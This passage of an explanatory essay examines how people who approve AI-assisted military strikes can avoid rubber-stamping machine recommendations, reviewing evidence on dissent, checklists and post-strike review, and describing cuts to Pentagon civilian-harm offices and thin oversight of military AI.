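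Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that future training would have to find the right balance between humans and machines, and warned of the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". His worry is close to Dorsey and Bo's, although he has much more faith in what the software can offer.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

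Some procedures might get approvers to decide for themselves instead of ratifying a decision already made. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from laboratory studies and other professions, because armed forces have published almost no trials of them.

The Air Force inspector general recommended red-teaming after the Kabul strike. Experiments suggest that a challenger is more useful when the disagreement is real. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better ideas with a real dissenter than with someone playing devil's advocate. A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement also did more than staged disagreement to stop groups from favouring information that supported their first choice. A strike cell would therefore do better to listen to an analyst who already has doubts than to assign someone without doubts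 to argue against the strike. In Uruzgan, the screeners had doubts but could not speak directly to the ground commander.

The commentary in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that would continuously test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Fatigue and career concerns wouldn't affect the software, but if it used the same database as the targeting system, it would repeat that system's errors. In Minab, it would have needed newer satellite images or the Iranian business listings to catch the error. The commentary also acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

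A checklist could include a direct question about contrary evidence, but the wording would probably matter. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people became less biased when they had to imagine how they would judge a study with the opposite result, while an instruction to be fair and unbiased had little effect. Asking "How would this day look if the driver were an aid worker?" is therefore likely to work better than asking "Are you certain?"

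The results for a more elaborate version are less clear. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) studied a formal method in which analysts compare every piece of evidence with several explanations. In a test with 50 intelligence analysts, they found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. Under official American standards, intelligence analysts are already supposed to consider alternatives, but those standards apply more to written reports than to live video.

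Forensic science offers some support for analysing each source separately. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that each expert had matched years earlier in real cases, but told them that the prints came from a notorious mistaken match. Four of the five changed their conclusions. The sample was very small, but the prints had not changed, so what the experts were told probably made the difference. This supports having one analyst describe a video before hearing the tip. A targeting cell that is planning days ahead can easily spare the extra analyst and the few more minutes.

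Logging refusals takes little effort, but no published study has tested whether it improves decisions about strikes. A useful log would include proposals that staff withdrew after a commander hesitated, along with the reasons. Commanders should not be given a quota of refusals, because one who had to refuse one proposal in 20 could pick the least important each time and meet the quota without examining the others carefully.

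The best evidence for reviewing strikes afterwards comes from Afghanistan. NATO set up a unit there in 2008 to track civilian casualties and tightened its rules on air strikes in 2009. The UN mission attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops rose. Some mixture of better review, stricter rules and changes in the fighting caused the fall, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Reviews also need reliable facts about who died, but American investigators in Iraq and Syria hardly ever visited a strike site.

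### The civilian-harm plan after 2025

The Pentagon had adopted several of these remedies in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The plan called for measures against misidentification and confirmation bias, better data on civilian harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training. Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre.

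In early 2025, soon after Pete Hegseth took office, the Pentagon moved to close the offices responsible for this work. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* describes his changes as a dismantling, and reports that he favours "maximum lethality" and has derided "stupid rules of engagement". The outlet is openly critical of him, but the Pentagon's own inspector general reported serious losses in May 2026. Staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

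The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called one of its "key updates". Commanders may now have better guidance but fewer specialists to help them follow it. The loss of the data platform also matters for the people who approve strikes, because a command needs records of past outcomes to find out whose judgements were reliable.

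Oversight of military AI is also thin. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these 10 projects identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. A commander can't know a system's error rate in the field unless someone has measured it. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had permission for 10 staff but had filled only three posts by February. The 10 projects can't represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

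On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that one person supervising several systems could catch a bad recommendation in time.

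Joseph Chapa, a former officer who writes on military ethics, urged lawmakers to consider more than how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its output. Those questions apply equally to a weapon and to a program that only advises, so rules based on them would avoid the gap in Directive 3000.09. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has only a limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike on civilians.

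That month three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have full access to information about two reported failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* stresses that nobody has independently confirmed either one. In the first, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in Minab. This could be consistent with the account of Albergotti's sources, who blamed people, because people may have failed to update the platform's data. In the second, the military called off an operation to intercept a target after intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific reportedly included an AI-generated falsehood. If that report is accurate, an investigation could establish who caught the error, what evidence they used and how long they had.
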